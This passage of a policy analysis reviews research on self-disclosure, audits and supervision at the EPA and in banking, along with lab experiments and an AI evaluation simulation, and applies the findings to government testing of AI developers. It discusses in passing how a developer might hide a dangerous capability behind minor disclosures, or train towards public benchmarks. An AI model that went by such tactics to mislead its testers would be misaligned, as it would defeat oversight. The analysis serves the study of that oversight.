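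In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) compared 688 facilities that disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. After disclosing, facilities had 17% fewer inspections than the comparison group would suggest. They also had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured tanks, which is about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Facilities report these releases themselves, so part of the drop could be due to less reporting.

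Regulators therefore seem to have been right, on average, to scrutinize facilities less after they reported their own violations, and the 2011 version of the study also concludes this. In the 2008 version, the improvement was limited to facilities with clean records, where inspections and accidental releases both fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations neither improved significantly nor received fewer inspections.

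Stafford found nearly the opposite. Facilities with poor records gained the most from disclosing. Without a disclosure, a typical one was almost ten times as likely to face an inspection as a facility with a good record, and after a disclosure the two were about equally likely. The studies cover different laws and periods, which may explain the disagreement. If Stafford is right, a company with a bad record can lower its chance of inspection by disclosing a violation.

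The violations that companies disclose are often minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often concerned reporting than emissions. According to Stafford, over 90% of the disclosed violations were failures of reporting and record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that some companies disclose small violations to discourage inspections or distract regulators from larger problems. The policy also favors minor disclosures, since it excludes violations that cause serious harm and does not waive penalties based on the money a company saved by breaking the rules.

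An AI developer could try the same tactic by publishing a long list of minor flaws and leaving out a serious one. This would work only if officials tested less because of the list. Reporting a dangerous capability, by contrast, gives testers something to examine. The EPA's experience therefore suggests that inspections and leniency can lead companies to disclose small violations, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would disclose the most dangerous ones.

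Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later research by Short and Toffel as showing that companies keep their self-policing promises more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where fines are small compared with developers' revenue. But government testers mostly examine models, and they would also have to examine the company to find out whether it follows its own safety framework.

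### Bank examiners and corrected accounts

Bank examiners can make a bank correct what it has published, a power that the American AI testing agreements do not mention. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) studied whether stricter regulators use this power more. Many American banks have both a state and a federal regulator, and each gives the bank a confidential rating. Costello and colleagues measured how strict state regulators were by comparing their ratings with the federal ratings of the same banks, so a state's regulators would not look strict merely because its banks were weak.

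Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* describes a study of errors that overstated commercial banks' capital from 2001 to 2010. Banks with stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income. The effect strengthened in 2007, as the housing crisis began to show, and weakened after 2008, when lenient regulators may also have become more careful.

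The study shows that strict examiners improve the public record, but not whether banks become more candid beforehand, because a forced correction is not voluntary disclosure. Banks that expect a strict examiner may also make fewer errors in the first place, which would reduce the number of restatements. *Financial statements and reality* analysed revisions to banks' quarterly reports and found that banks with new or emerging difficulties often significantly under-reported them, intentionally or not. Examinations played a large part in getting these problems into the accounts.

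A confidential bank examination can still inform the public, because the bank publishes its corrected accounts even though the examiner's rating stays secret. Governments could copy this in AI by requiring a developer to correct its safety report whenever a confidential test contradicts it. This would be harder to enforce than in banking, because bank examiners work from settled accounting rules and see the same kinds of loans year after year, whereas AI developers and testers can reasonably disagree about what a test result means.

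CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that confidential supervision makes banks more opaque and so interferes with the pricing of risk. It adds that more disclosure would show how competent the regulators are. The article does not test these claims. Its concern about regulators' competence applies at least as much to AI testing centres that publish neither their results nor their methods.

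Formal penalties may even discourage companies from volunteering bad news. Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 public firms over eight years. Of these, 170 voluntarily restated their earnings to disclose past wrongdoing. Firms were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal regulatory sanctions. This may differ from the EPA's programme because a firm that restates its earnings can lose investors' trust, which a regulator can't restore by waiving a fine. AI developers watch each other closely, so if one company publishes a kind of test result, the rest could face similar pressure to do so.

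### Predicting how others will react to evidence

Researchers cannot observe in field studies how a company expects an audit to change a regulator's beliefs. They can measure such expectations in laboratory experiments, but the participants are not companies.

The theory that developers exaggerate less when they expect an audit assumes that they correctly predict how evidence will change the government's belief. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict another person's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants knew the other person's initial beliefs and how accurate the evidence would be. Some also saw the evidence, while others had to predict its average effect in advance, as a developer must before an audit.

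When predictors started with the same belief as the other person, they expected the evidence to cause no change on average, as Bayes' rule implies. When they disagreed with the other person, they expected the evidence to bring that person closer to their own view, even on political statements. But they expected accurate evidence to change the person's view only slightly more than inaccurate evidence would.

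The theory predicts a larger difference. A developer that thought like the participants would expect a 90% accurate audit to shift the government's belief only slightly more than a 75% accurate one.

Agranov and Detkova attribute this mainly to people expecting others to be stubborn. Predictors expected the other person to stick to an initial belief more than they themselves would, and more than that person really did. Predictors also let the other person's initial belief influence their predictions of what the evidence would show, when they should have relied only on their own initial belief.

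If developers make these mistakes, announcing an audit should still reduce exaggeration, but making the audit more accurate would reduce it less than the theory predicts. A developer that thinks officials are slow to change their minds expects to keep more of what it gains by misleading them. Experience might correct this belief, since large developers submit models repeatedly and can see how officials respond. However, the participants had no reason to mislead anyone, and they knew exactly how accurate the evidence was, which nobody knows for most tests of dangerous capabilities.

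### Free evidence and purchased evidence

Disclosure usually makes an audit less valuable to a government, but *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues reports an exception that depends on timing.

Participants had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Each participant saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more at a price that changed from round to round. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of experimental money and a wrong one 300. Some participants saw all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four afterwards. The experiment involved 72 students, mainly from a university in Guatemala, and 84 from one in California.

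The table shows the highest price per ball at which buying any would raise a participant's average earnings, calculated from these payoffs.

| Free balls seen so far | Free balls still to come | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of one colour, 1 of the other | 0 | 6 |
| 2 of one colour, 0 of the other | 2 | 16 |
| 2 of each colour | 0 | 70 |
| 1 of each colour | 2 | 34 |

A participant who has seen three red balls and one blue one needs at least three more balls to change the guess, so buying one or two is a waste of money. A participant who has seen two red balls and expects two more free ones can benefit from buying just one, because the free balls might both be blue and the purchased one would then break the tie. If the colours are already tied, any ball can decide the guess, so expecting free ones makes buying less worthwhile. As this reasoning predicts, the prospect of free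 balls led participants to buy more when the evidence favoured one colour and less when it was evenly balanced.

A government that leans towards approving a model may likewise have more reason to run a small test if it expects the developer to publish further results. If it is undecided, expecting those results gives it a reason not to pay for the test. The comparison works better for governments than for developers, because the participants gained only by guessing correctly, whereas a developer wants approval. It also leaves out the developer's choice of what to publish. The free balls were drawn at random, but a developer might withhold a result that would have changed the government's mind.

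### A simulated market for AI evaluations

Simulations can include more features of the AI industry than an experiment with a jar of balls can. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI developers, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models make the decisions of developers, funders and the regulator, and in others fixed rules do. The regulator cannot see how capable or safe a model really is, so it relies on published scores, incidents and news reports. Its interventions can escalate.

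Dave and colleagues used the simulation to compare public benchmarks with ones whose questions and scoring weights are private. Private benchmarks reduced the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction in most cases, but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. Governments that rely on classified tests face a similar risk, because secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for a test but does not ensure that the test measures the right thing.

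The comparison does not directly test the effects of audits or disclosure rules, because Dave and colleagues did not vary them. The design would also make such effects hard to detect. The benchmark organisation measures each developer's model every round, with some random error, and always publishes the best score so far. After 40 rounds, a developer whose model had never improved would on average have a published score about 2.2 standard deviations above its true level. This imitates the habit of reporting only good results, but the simulated developers do not choose what is published, so the threat of an audit could not change how many bad scores they disclose.

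Other findings also depend on values that Dave and colleagues set by hand, such as how much each group of customers cares about safety. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do. To study crowding out, they would have to let developers decide which results to publish, add an auditor with independent evidence, and vary the price of an audit or the penalty for hiding a result while keeping everything else fixed. The number of developers would be realistic, but language models playing companies might repeat descriptions of corporate behaviour from their training data instead of responding to the simulated incentives.
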